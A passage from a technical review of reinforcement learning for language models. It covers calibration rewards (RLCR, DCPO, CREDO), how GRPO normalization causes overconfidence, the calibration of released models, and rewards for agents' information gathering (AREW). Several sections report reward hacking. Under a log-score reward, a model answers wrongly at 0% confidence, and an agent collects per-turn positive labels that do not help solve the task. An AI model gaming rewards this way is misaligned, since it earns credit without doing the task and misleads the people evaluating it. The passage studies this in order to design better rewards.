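| Pass@k reward | Progress on hard prompts, and mixed methods when the right one is unclear | Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B: pass@16 up 5 to 11 points in mathematics and programming (Walder and Karkhanis) | Can lower pass@1; rewards spread-out guessing; no signal if every attempt fails |
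| Several answers in one output | Distinct answers to the same question | Qwen3-8B: coverage of diagnoses up from 0.62 to 0.79 (Puri and colleagues) | First diagnosis less accurate; programs can differ only in syntax |

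## Why confidence outruns accuracy

Puri and colleagues' model, which lists diagnoses with probabilities, loses reward when those probabilities are wrong. Ordinary RLVR has no such penalty, and researchers often blame its absence for the overconfidence of reasoning models. How well this explanation holds depends on the kind of confidence being measured.

### Three readings of the same model

Suppose a model answers 100 history questions and gets 60 right, with an average token probability of 0.98 in its answers. When a user asks how sure it is, it writes "60%". Its token probabilities exceed its accuracy by 38 points, but its stated confidence is calibrated. The same model may still be overconfident when it forecasts, for example if it gives a 95% chance of rain on days when it rains 70% of the time. A model that always writes "70%" on those days is calibrated, even though it gives the token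 "70" a probability close to 1.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, took two of these readings from the same models. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on five benchmarks. They report ECE, AUROC and positive calibration error, which covers only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence doesn't separate the two.

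| Reading | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Positive calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, before training | 49.0 | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities, after GRPO | 60.4 | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated number, before training | 46.4 | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated number, after GRPO | 57.4 | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Measured by positive calibration error, overconfidence rose when confidence was taken from token probabilities and fell when the model stated its confidence as a number. The rise is less clear, because positive calibration error after training (0.362) is higher than ECE (0.248), which is impossible under the formula Ma and colleagues print. They presumably average over only the overconfident bins. If so, the answers that were still overconfident after training had a larger gap between confidence and accuracy, but there were probably fewer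 of them.

ECE fell on both readings, but Ma and colleagues point out that it can fall simply because accuracy rises. A model that always states 100% confidence has an ECE of 0.6 at 40% accuracy and 0.4 at 60%, without having learned anything about its own errors. AUROC doesn't have this problem, and it got worse on both readings. After training, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. Jin and colleagues and Dai and colleagues found a similar loss of separation in the token probabilities of other Qwen models.

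### What a correctness reward leaves uncorrected

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a 0-or-1 reward averages 0.3 whether the model states 5% or 95% confidence. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* that nothing in the training objective discourages the model from being confident when it is wrong.

Rewarding only correctness gives a model no incentive to either raise or lower its stated confidence. This explains why such training fails to fix overconfidence, but a rise in stated confidence must have some other cause.

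The feedback loop that makes likely successes more likely is an obvious possible explanation for overconfident token probabilities. Ma and colleagues also claim that any policy with the highest possible accuracy puts all its probability on a single correct answer, but the 50/50 policy in the prime example is a counterexample. Near-certainty is overconfident only when it carries over to questions the model gets wrong. Ma and colleagues argue that it will, because a model's probabilities change gradually between similar prompts, while the correct answer can change abruptly.

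Another possible cause is a change in which questions the model answers. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that models with stronger RLVR training attempt far more factual questions. If the model knows less about the extra questions but answers them just as confidently, its average overconfidence will rise.

When models state their confidence as a number, the evidence that training on correctness alone worsens calibration is weaker than usually suggested. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on a version of HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 on six unfamiliar sets of questions.

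Stated confidence rose by about the same amount on both sets of questions, but accuracy rose substantially only on HotpotQA. When a model is overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this calculation, stated confidence went from about 93% before training to 100% after on both sets. Accuracy went from 39.7% to 63.0% on HotpotQA and from 53.3% to 53.9% on the unfamiliar questions. Calibration improved on HotpotQA because accuracy rose more than stated confidence did.

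Some of that seven-point rise may come from how the researchers asked the models for their confidence. They prompted the base model to analyse its confidence and state it in its response. The trained model had never stated its confidence during training, so they appended a sentence to its finished answer and let it fill in the number. When they instead prompted the trained model to analyse its uncertainty first, its ECE on the unfamiliar questions was 0.39, about the same as the base model's. ECE on unfamiliar questions also barely rose when they repeated the experiment with other models. It stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and went from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B.

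These runs had no KL penalty, so nothing in the training objective kept the model's behaviour on other subjects close to the base model's. A penalty might have prevented the rise. But the base model's stated confidence was already about 93% when it was right about half the time, so staying close to it would have preserved most of the overconfidence.

### Paying for an accurate number

Damani and colleagues' remedy, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model write a confidence q after its answer. The reward is correctness minus the Brier score:

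R = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward simplifies to

p² − (q − p)²

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a model's average reward is 0.09 if it states 30% confidence, 0 if it states 60%, and −0.40 if it states 100%.

Their Theorem 1 has two parts. The calibration incentive is that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals p. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The correctness incentive is that, among answers with accurately stated confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. Both parts follow from the formula, because (q − p)² is zero only when q = p, and the remaining p² grows with p. With accurate confidence, an answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.09, while one with a 60%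 chance has an expected reward of 0.36.

The correctness incentive doesn't hold for every proper scoring rule. The log score charges −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. If it replaces the Brier score, an answer with accurately stated confidence has an expected reward of

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.3, this is −0.31. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of 0, earns 0. The model therefore does better by deliberately answering wrong than by giving its best guess, unless that guess has at least about a 65% chance of being right.

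The Brier and log scores differ in how much more they can penalize a right answer than a wrong one given with the same confidence. At a confidence of p, the Brier penalty is larger for a right answer by (1 − p)² − p², or 1 − 2p. This is never more than 1, so the correctness reward of 1 always offsets it. For the log score, the difference is ln[(1 − p)/p], which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no fixed correctness reward can always offset it.

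Damani and colleagues compared the log score and the Brier score on a guessing game. The model sees up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and predicts the next draw. It may also answer −1, which is always wrong. With the log score, the model learned to answer −1 at 0% confidence almost every time, which gave it perfect calibration and zero accuracy. With the Brier score, it made real predictions, with 34.4% accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the log score did not cause this collapse, and the model reached 59.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.07. A Brier reward with no correctness term did cause a collapse on HotpotQA, because a wrong answer at 0% confidence then earns the highest possible reward.

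### What RLCR achieved

The HotpotQA training set had 20,000 questions. The researchers removed none, one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer each question, to vary how much evidence was missing. They sampled 32 responses per question with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. The classifier in the table is a second 7-billion-parameter model, which they trained to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right.

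| Training | HotpotQA accuracy (%) | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy (%) | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 0.53 | 53.3 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |

RLCR removed nearly all the calibration error on HotpotQA and about half of it elsewhere, with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward. Without the written analysis of uncertainty, the RLCR model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.09 on HotpotQA, while adding the analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

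The improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones was smaller. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, against 0.37 for correctness-only training, but a model with 62.1% accuracy that always stated 62.1% confidence would score 0.235, with an ECE of zero. Much of the improvement therefore amounts to learning the right average. RLCR's AUROC was 0.69, up from 0.50. The correctness-only model's answer-token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, so they contained information about its errors that was missing from its stated confidence. On unfamiliar questions, the RLCR model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

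RLCR can also weaken the incentive to explore hard problems. At a stated confidence of q, a right answer earns 2q more than a wrong one. The difference is 1.8 at 90% confidence but only 0.1 at 5%, whereas with a plain correctness reward it is always 1. A policy that accurately reports low confidence on hard problems therefore gains little reward from solving them more often, unless the algorithm rescales each group's rewards.

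This could explain part of the loss of accuracy that Ma and colleagues found when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. The RLCR model scored 7.2 points lower on AIME 2024 than the GRPO model did when it also stated its confidence (32.8% against 40.0%), and 4.2 points lower on AIME 2025. It was slightly more accurate on the three easier benchmarks.

### How GRPO can spoil a proper score

A proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee calibrated forecasts, because the training algorithm may distort the reward before using it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) demonstrated this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* with events whose outcomes are partly random. The model forecasts the probability q that an event will happen. The reward is the log-likelihood of the outcome, which is ln q if the event happens and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The average reward is highest when q is the true probability.

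Their synthetic task had 10,000 questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden probability of a "yes". The model was a table of adjustable probabilities for 99 possible forecasts, from 0.01 to 0.99. They also trained Qwen3-4B, using outcomes from a real CRISPR experiment, to predict whether reducing a particular gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells.

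| Algorithm | Synthetic ECE | CRISPR ECE | CRISPR AUROC | CRISPR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

On the synthetic task, the model trained with GRPO ended up predicting 0.99 for every category with a true probability above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it. Accuracy hardly dropped in either experiment, because it depends only on which side of 0.5 a forecast is, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the overconfidence.

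Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation causes the overconfidence. All the forecasts in a group are scored against the same outcome. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and a group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.8. If the event happens, 0.8 gets a higher reward than 0.7, and its advantage before division is +0.067. If it doesn't happen, 0.8 gets a lower reward, and its advantage is −0.203. The average is 0.7 × 0.067 − 0.3 × 0.203, or −0.014, so without the division, training would correctly discourage the forecast of 0.8.

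Dividing by the standard deviation turns these advantages into +1 and −1. The average becomes 0.7 − 0.3, or +0.4, so training now favours 0.8. It would favour 0.99 over 0.8 by the same amount. Under the log score, a confident wrong answer lowers the score much more than a confident right answer raises it, and the division removes that difference.

For larger groups, Bereket and Leskovec show that the expected advantage of a forecast q is approximately

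p[r(q,1) − μ₁]/σ₁ + (1 − p)[r(q,0) − μ₀]/σ₀

where r(q,1) and r(q,0) are the rewards if the event does and doesn't happen, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards in each case. Suppose the forecasts lie close to a value m, with a standard deviation of s. If the event happens, a forecast of q earns about (q − m)/m more than average, and σ₁ is about s/m, so the ratio is (q − m)/s. If it doesn't happen, the same steps give −(q − m)/s. The expected advantage is then about

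(2p − 1)(q − m)/s

When p is above 0.5, this favours higher forecasts wherever the policy currently is, so the forecasts keep rising until they reach the maximum. Without the division, the expected advantage is about

(p − m)(q − m)/[m(1 − m)]

which favours higher forecasts when m is below p and lower ones when m is above it. The policy therefore settles at the true probability.

The same cancellation occurs with a Brier reward. Bereket and Leskovec calculated the advantages under that reward and saw a similar bias, though they didn't train a model with it. They ruled out clipping as the cause, because the synthetic results were the same with and without it. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 didn't prevent the overconfidence on the CRISPR task either. They evaluated the GRPO model late in training, after its validation reward had begun to fall, so an earlier checkpoint would probably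 have been less overconfident.

This mechanism applies only when developers reward calibration, so it can't explain overconfidence after ordinary RLVR, where the reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence. In RLCR, if every response in a group gives the same answer, the group is equivalent to a set of forecasts of one event, and dividing by the standard deviation would push the stated confidence towards 0 or 1. Damani and colleagues left out this division, which may have contributed to their results.

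### Training the confidence separately

RLCR gives one reward to the whole response, so a badly chosen confidence score also lowers the advantage of good reasoning. Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict while a model is overconfident. If confident responses are more often right, a training step that makes them rarer also makes right answers rarer. This conflict is compatible with Theorem 1, which describes the best possible policy and not the steps that lead to it.

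DCPO calculates separate advantages for the reasoning and the confidence, and applies each only to its own tokens. The confidence target combines whether the individual answer was right with the share of answers in its group that were right. DCPO reached 60.8% average accuracy and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR.

DCPO penalises the absolute distance between the stated confidence and a target, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose 70% of a group's answers are right, the model can't tell which, and the target is the average of the group's accuracy and the answer's own correctness (1 or 0). The target is then 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones. Stating 0.85 gives an average penalty of 0.15, while stating the accurate 0.70 gives 0.21. The method works reasonably well in practice, but its reward favours some overconfidence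 in a case like this.

Fan and colleagues see another problem with having the model write its confidence as text. The numbers cluster on a few values, which right and wrong answers share, even after training with RLCR or DCPO. Their alternative, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and defines confidence as the probability of H divided by the combined probability of both. This quantity varies smoothly with the model's parameters, so training can adjust it directly instead of sampling numbers and rewarding the better ones. They report better accuracy and calibration than the earlier methods in mathematics and programming.

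### Learning from wrong answers without reinforcement learning

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCaR*, look for the cause of overconfidence in the training data. They start from STaR, in which a model generates solutions and trains on only the correct ones by ordinary supervised learning, so it never trains on examples of its own failure. EpiCaR also keeps the wrong solutions and uses them for a second task, in which the model reads a solution and answers "yes" or "no" to whether it is correct. The model still learns how to reason only from correct solutions. Its confidence is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

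They ran three rounds of this on the MATH competition problems.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, STaR | ECE, EpiCaR | AUROC, STaR | AUROC, EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 | 0.491 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 | 0.562 | 0.568 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 | 0.570 | 0.595 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 | 0.430 | 0.637 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 | 0.765 | 0.835 |
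| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 | 0.710 | 0.797 |

EpiCaR separated right answers from wrong ones better than STaR for all six models, and its accuracy was higher for all but the smallest Llama. Its effect on expected calibration error (ECE) depended on model size, and calibration became worse in the two smallest models. Yeom and colleagues recommend the method mainly for models with at least 3 billion parameters.

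The table only partly supports their explanation of overconfidence. Training on successes alone made ECE much worse for Qwen-3-4B, but ECE changed little for the Llama models and improved slightly for Qwen-3-8B. The explanation also doesn't apply directly to GRPO, which uses wrong answers too, although only to make them less likely.

The large improvement for Llama-3-3B needs careful interpretation. That model solved only 8.6% of the problems, so a constant confidence of 8.6% would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.078, better than EpiCaR's 0.097. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) never uses ECE to choose between methods. The result for Qwen-3-8B is more convincing. That model was right about half the time, and a constant confidence of 50% would have a Brier score of 0.25, worse than EpiCaR's 0.206.

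### Calibration of released models in 2026

Released models vary a great deal in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting, 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, but 0.344 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A human tester had a lower ECE than any of the models. Newer models often did better than older ones from the same company. For example, the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had an ECE of 0.198, and Claude Opus 4.1 had 0.124.

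On a benchmark of mathematical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. The other models were much more overconfident. Claude Opus 4.5 was only 41% accurate, so a model can be fairly well calibrated on a task it mostly fails.

Low calibration error on one test doesn't carry over to the next, even for closely related models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Nearly all its confidence ratings were between 90% and 100%, so they were of little use for identifying wrong answers. Claude Fable 5's ratings varied more and were better calibrated.

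The largest gap between confidence and accuracy comes from a model's forecasts of its own success at research. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, with a probability for each. It then tried to settle them using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. An audit removed 13 problems, mostly because they already had solutions or were badly stated. For the remaining 87, the model's average forecast was 61.7%, and it settled nine (10.3%).

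| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast (%) | Settled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5 | 4.8 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1 | 5.3 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4 | 17.6 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5 | 37.5 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0 | 0 |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. Part of the gap comes from the design, because the model chose the problems, and a list of problems with forecasts above 50% will contain many whose difficulty it underestimated. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible way to simplify a problem for a complete proof.

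The forecasts were still useful for ranking. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the model settled 4 of the 17 problems that had forecasts of at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, the standard error of that AUROC is about 0.1, and some of the settled problems shared an argument, so the ranking could be noticeably better or worse than it appears.

None of these measurements isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Isolating it would require testing the same model before and after a known training run, as Damani and colleagues and Ma and colleagues did with small open models. The low errors of some released models show that strong reasoning and fairly accurate stated confidence can coexist, but they don't show which part of training produced the accurate confidence.

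## Why agents stop gathering information, and how to reward it

A model may accurately report that it is only 60% sure of an answer and still fail to ask the question that would settle it. A doctor might read a short note about a patient with a cough and be able to ask a few questions before choosing a diagnosis. She has to choose questions whose answers would separate the possible diagnoses, which Zou and colleagues call action selection. She also has to change her mind by the right amount after each reply, which they call belief tracking. A language model agent needs both skills to benefit from a conversation over several turns. When training rewards only the final answer, improving one skill earns little reward while the other is weak.

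### Good questions with ignored answers

Suppose two diagnoses are equally likely. A good question separates them completely, and a poor one reveals nothing. The doctor asks the good question with probability g, makes proper use of the reply with probability u, and otherwise guesses. Her chance of a correct diagnosis is

0.5 + 0.5gu

If she uses only 10% of replies, a good question raises her accuracy from 50% to 55%. That difference would reach two standard errors after about 800 attempts with good questions and 800 with poor ones. If she used every reply, a good question would raise her accuracy to 100%, and about four attempts of each kind would be enough. When she ignores most replies, the reward after a good question depends mostly on luck, so it provides little information for training her to ask good questions rather than poor ones.

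In the same way, poor questions make it harder to learn to update. If the doctor asks the good question 5% of the time, learning to use every reply perfectly raises her accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. If she never asks it, her accuracy is the same however she reads the empty replies, so she can't learn from them.

For a policy with one logit for each skill, the expected gradient on the question logit is 0.5g(1 − g)u, and the gradient on the updating logit is 0.5u(1 − u)g. Both gradients are about 0.0012 when g and u are 5%, and about 50 times larger (0.0625) when g and u are 50%. The gradients are always positive, so training eventually improves both skills. But when both start near zero, halving the starting probabilities roughly quadruples the time this takes.

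Zou and colleagues describe a state they call information self-locking. The agent asks uninformative questions, makes little use of the replies, and gets too weak a training signal to improve at either skill.

### Films, patients and faulty devices

They looked for self-locking in three kinds of task. In preference estimation, the model sees films with scores on several attributes and must estimate how much a simulated user cares about each attribute. It picks two films and a few attributes, and the user states which film is better on those attributes alone. In MediQ, the model questions a simulated patient before choosing among four answers to a medical question. In FloDial, it asks a simulated customer yes-or-no questions to find the cause of a technical problem. Fixed rules generate the user's replies about films, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct simulates the patient and the customer.

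The agent asks a question in one turn and writes down updated scores for the candidates in the next, so the researchers can measure the two skills separately.

A question that asks the user to choose between two films counts as informative if each film is better than the other on at least one chosen attribute. Suppose film A scores 0.9 for acting and 0.2 for music, and film B scores 0.3 and 0.7. A user who prefers A must care about acting at least 0.83 times as much as about music. If A scored higher on both, every user would prefer it, and the reply would reveal nothing. Updating is measured by the increase in cosine similarity between the model's estimate of the user's weights and the true weights.

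MediQ measures a question by the number of new clinical facts it brings out. It measures updating by the change in the gap between the right answer's score and the highest score for a wrong answer.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 200 steps with PPO and gave a reward only at the end of the conversation. A question's advantage in these runs therefore combines its own contribution with the effect of everything that came after it.

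### Higher rewards without better questions

Zou and colleagues found that Qwen's reward rose during training on both MediQ and a film task with two attributes per question, but its questions became no more informative, and sometimes less so. The model got slightly better at updating its beliefs. On a version of the film task with three attributes per question, only about one in twenty of the trained model's questions was informative.

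They then kept the questions and replies fixed and replaced the model's own updates with those of a hand-written rule or a stronger reasoning model. Question quality now correlated much more strongly with reward. Since only the updates differed between the two conditions, this is direct evidence that poor updating hides the value of good questions.

A third test replaced every patient reply in MediQ with "Unknown".

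| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the patient's replies | 41.25 | 61.00 |
| Score with every reply "Unknown" | 30.50 | 55.50 |
| Belief consistency | 78.7 | 92.8 |

Guessing among four answers would score 25. The patient's replies accounted for 10.75 of the 16.25 points above that level before training, and 5.5 of the 36 points above it after training. The trained model scored higher without information from the replies than the untrained model did with it, so most of the improvement came from answering better from the initial description.

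Zou and colleagues interpret the rise in belief consistency as stubbornness, since the model increasingly kept to its first judgement. But a model also has less reason to revise its first judgement when that judgement is right more often. The smaller contribution of the replies is better evidence of self-locking, but the difference between 10.75 and 5.5 could partly be chance, because the scores come in quarter-points, which suggests a test of about 400 cases.

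In the paper's main results, Qwen scores 39.00 on MediQ before training, not 41.25, and 50.50 after plain PPO training, not 61.00. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains the difference. The two experiments may have used different checkpoints or test cases, so their scores shouldn't be compared with each other.

### How long self-locking must last

Theorem 3.4 in the paper puts a limit on how quickly an agent can leave this state. Let Ψ be the probability that the agent's belief gives to the true answer. The theorem uses two quantities:

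- I, the expected total rise in Ψ if a perfect Bayesian reasoner processed the replies to the agent's questions, which measures the questions alone.
- C, the expected sum of all the rises in Ψ that the agent's own updates produce, ignoring any falls.

The agent is in the self-locking regime when I is at most δ and C is at most ε, where δ and ε are small thresholds. For a training step of size η, the theorem bounds the improvements by

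ΔI ≤ ηαC

ΔC ≤ η(β₁I + β₂C)

plus terms that become negligible as η shrinks. The constants α, β₁ and β₂ depend on the model and the task. Questions can improve only in proportion to how well the agent currently updates, while updating can improve in proportion to both quantities. The β₂C term allows the agent to learn to use the same evidence better, which fits the slight early gains in updating.

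These bounds imply that the agent stays in the regime for at least

K = (1/ηm) ln[(ε + ρη)/(I₀ + ρη)]

steps, where I₀ is the initial value of I, m is the larger of α and β₁ + β₂, and ρη is a small correction. If ε is ten times I₀ and the correction is negligible, K is 2.3/(ηm). That is 230 steps if ηm is 0.01, which is longer than the PPO runs, but only 23 steps if ηm is 0.1. Zou and colleagues don't estimate these constants for their models, so the theorem doesn't show that any of their runs was stuck. It also doesn't show that escape is impossible, because K is a minimum stay. And it analyses separate updates to the two skills, whereas real training changes both through shared parameters.

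The proof assumes that the same question always gets the same reply in a given case, that the expected reward depends smoothly on the agent's final confidence in the truth, and that harmful changes of belief are equally likely after any question. It also assumes that the information left to find is never much more than I, whatever belief the agent reaches.

A further assumption limits how much the agent can learn from one reply, on average, to a fixed multiple of C. Suppose that 1% of the time the agent asks an excellent question that raises its confidence in the truth by 0.5, and otherwise it learns nothing. C is then 0.005, so the multiple has to be at least 100. That makes α at least 100 times larger than with a multiple of 1, and the guaranteed stay can become very short. Reinforcement learning works by making rare successes more common, so the theorem's guarantee is weakest where an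 agent has a rare success to build on.

The proof also leaves out a training signal that rewards keeping the initial belief. Suppose every question is useless, and the agent keeps its initial 50% confidence in the right answer in half its attempts and loses it in the rest. I and C are both zero, so the proof's bound on the reward signal for updating is also zero. Yet training would favour the attempts that kept the initial belief. The proof misses this because it treats the initial confidence as a constant baseline. This signal would also help explain why belief consistency rose in MediQ.

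### Moving credit to the useful turns

The remedy, AREW, leaves the final reward alone and shifts credit between the turns of a conversation. It has four steps:

1. Label each question +1 if it drew out information and −1 if it didn't. In MediQ, a question gets +1 if it isn't a repeat and the patient can answer it.
2. Label each update +1 or −1. In most of the tasks, an update after an informative reply gets +1 if it moves the model towards the known answer.
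3. Within each conversation, divide +1 equally among the turns labelled +1, and −1 equally among those labelled −1.
4. Multiply these shares by a strength λ and add them to the ordinary advantages.

For example, a doctor asks two informative questions and three useless ones, then gets the diagnosis wrong, and every question has an advantage of −0.5. With λ = 0.6, each informative question gains 0.3, which brings its advantage to −0.2, and each useless one loses 0.2, which brings its advantage to −0.7. The useless questions therefore lose much more probability. If every attempt in a GRPO group had failed, all the advantages would have started at zero and become +0.3 for the informative questions and −0.2 for the useless ones.

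The adjustments sum to zero, so the agent can't increase its total credit just by asking more questions. But AREW adds nothing when all the labels in a conversation are the same. If 5% of questions are informative, about 23% of five-question conversations contain at least one informative question. An agent that never asks an informative question gets no help from AREW, so the coverage problem remains.

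The table shows test scores for plain PPO, AREW with only the question labels, and AREW with both kinds of label. The last two film tasks let the user consider all the attributes at once, and they use a graded reward.

| Task | Qwen, PPO | Qwen, question labels | Qwen, both | Llama, PPO | Llama, question labels | Llama, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, 2 attributes per question | 24.00 | 46.00 | 49.33 | 27.33 | 49.00 | 54.67 |
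| Films, 3 attributes per question | 18.33 | 32.00 | 80.33 | 11.00 | 73.00 | 77.67 |
| Films, all 8 attributes | 30.52 | 39.62 | 47.89 | 55.21 | 55.61 | 61.28 |
| Films, all 6 attributes | 32.03 | 42.10 | 44.47 | 6.00 | 56.91 | 54.65 |
| MediQ | 50.50 | 57.25 | 61.25 | 63.50 | 71.75 | 70.75 |
| FloDial, easy | 37.33 | 43.67 | 41.00 | 24.33 | 41.67 | 44.33 |
| FloDial, hard | 21.33 | 36.00 | 42.33 | 31.00 | 42.00 | 49.00 |

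Every AREW score is higher than the corresponding PPO score, but the rise from 18.33 to 80.33 is unusually large. Qwen's other gains with both kinds of label range from 4 to 25 points. The largest Llama gains are on film tasks where plain PPO had lowered the untrained model's score or barely changed it.

### What the labels reward

AREW's training labels are closely related to the researchers' own measures of questioning and updating, so better scores on those measures are weak evidence that AREW improved these skills. Zou and colleagues therefore also had GPT-5 rate both skills with a rubric. The table compares Qwen trained with plain PPO to Qwen trained with AREW using both kinds of label.

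| Task and skill | Own measure, PPO | Own measure, AREW | GPT-5 rating, PPO | GPT-5 rating, AREW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (3 attributes), questions | 0.049 | 0.834 | 0.177 | 0.669 |
| Films (3 attributes), updating | −0.005 | 0.014 | 0.238 | 0.459 |
| MediQ, questions | 0.222 | 0.539 | 0.275 | 0.335 |
| MediQ, updating | 0.060 | 0.103 | 0.355 | 0.666 |
| FloDial (hard), questions | 0.250 | 0.370 | 0.343 | 0.468 |
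| FloDial (hard), updating | 0.130 | 0.790 | 0.495 | 0.636 |

All the ratings improved, but the questions in MediQ improved by only 0.06 according to GPT-5, compared with 0.32 on the researchers' measure. The gap is also large for updating in FloDial, where the labels have an obvious weakness. After a "yes" or "no", the model's update gets +1 whenever the right candidate's score rises. Because the model can change each candidate's score independently, it could earn that label by raising every score, which wouldn't help identify the right candidate.

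FloDial's question labels favour confirmation. A question earns +1 if the answer is "yes" and 0 if it is "no", even though both answers can be equally informative, as when a question splits eight equally likely faults into two groups of four. Even a sensible question gets the answer "Unknown" and a label of −1 if it doesn't match an item on the reference list.

To test how much errors in the labels matter, Zou and colleagues flipped a random share of them.

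| Labels flipped | Films, 3 attributes | FloDial, hard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO, no labels | 18.3 | 21.3 |
| 0% | 80.3 | 36.0 |
| 10% | 40.0 | 30.3 |
| 20% | 65.0 | 29.0 |
| 30% | 31.3 | 27.6 |
| 40% | 22.3 | 30.6 |
| 50% | 30.3 | 23.3 |

They prove that, to a first approximation, AREW makes questions more informative only if its labels are right more than half the time, with influential turns weighted more heavily. Flipping 50% of the labels makes them random, so this result predicts no benefit. The film score was still 12 points above plain PPO, and it was higher with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%. Scores on this task probably vary a great deal between training runs, so a 10-point gain could well be noise, but the 62-point gain with clean labels is too large to be explained by that variation alone.

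A simpler method adds the same labels directly to the reward. With clean labels, it scored 73.67 on the three-attribute film task, close to AREW's 80.33, so most of the benefit came from having feedback on each turn. The gap widened when 20% of the labels were flipped, with the direct reward scoring 32.33 and AREW 65.00. When the researchers randomly changed 30% of the negative labels to positive, the direct reward scored 23.33 and AREW 30.67. The direct reward also led to nearly six positive labels for every negative one, compared with 1.6 under AREW. The agent trained with the direct reward had learned to collect positive labels that had little to do with solving the task.

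### Paying for information gain

A +1 label doesn't show how much a reply helped. An information-gain reward measures this by the change in the probability that a model gives to the known right answer y*:

rₜ = ln p(y* | evidence up to turn t) − ln p(y* | evidence before turn t)

If a reply raises the probability of the right diagnosis from 5% to 20%, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (a nat is the unit of information measured with natural logarithms). A rise from 20% to 80% gets the same reward because it also multiplies the probability by four.

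The rewards for successive turns add up to the total change. If the probability of the right answer goes from 5% to 20%, then 10%, then 60%, the rewards for the three turns are +1.39, −0.69 and +1.79. They sum to ln 12, or about 2.48, the same as the reward for a direct jump from 5% to 60%. An agent therefore can't increase its total reward by losing confidence in the right answer and then recovering it.

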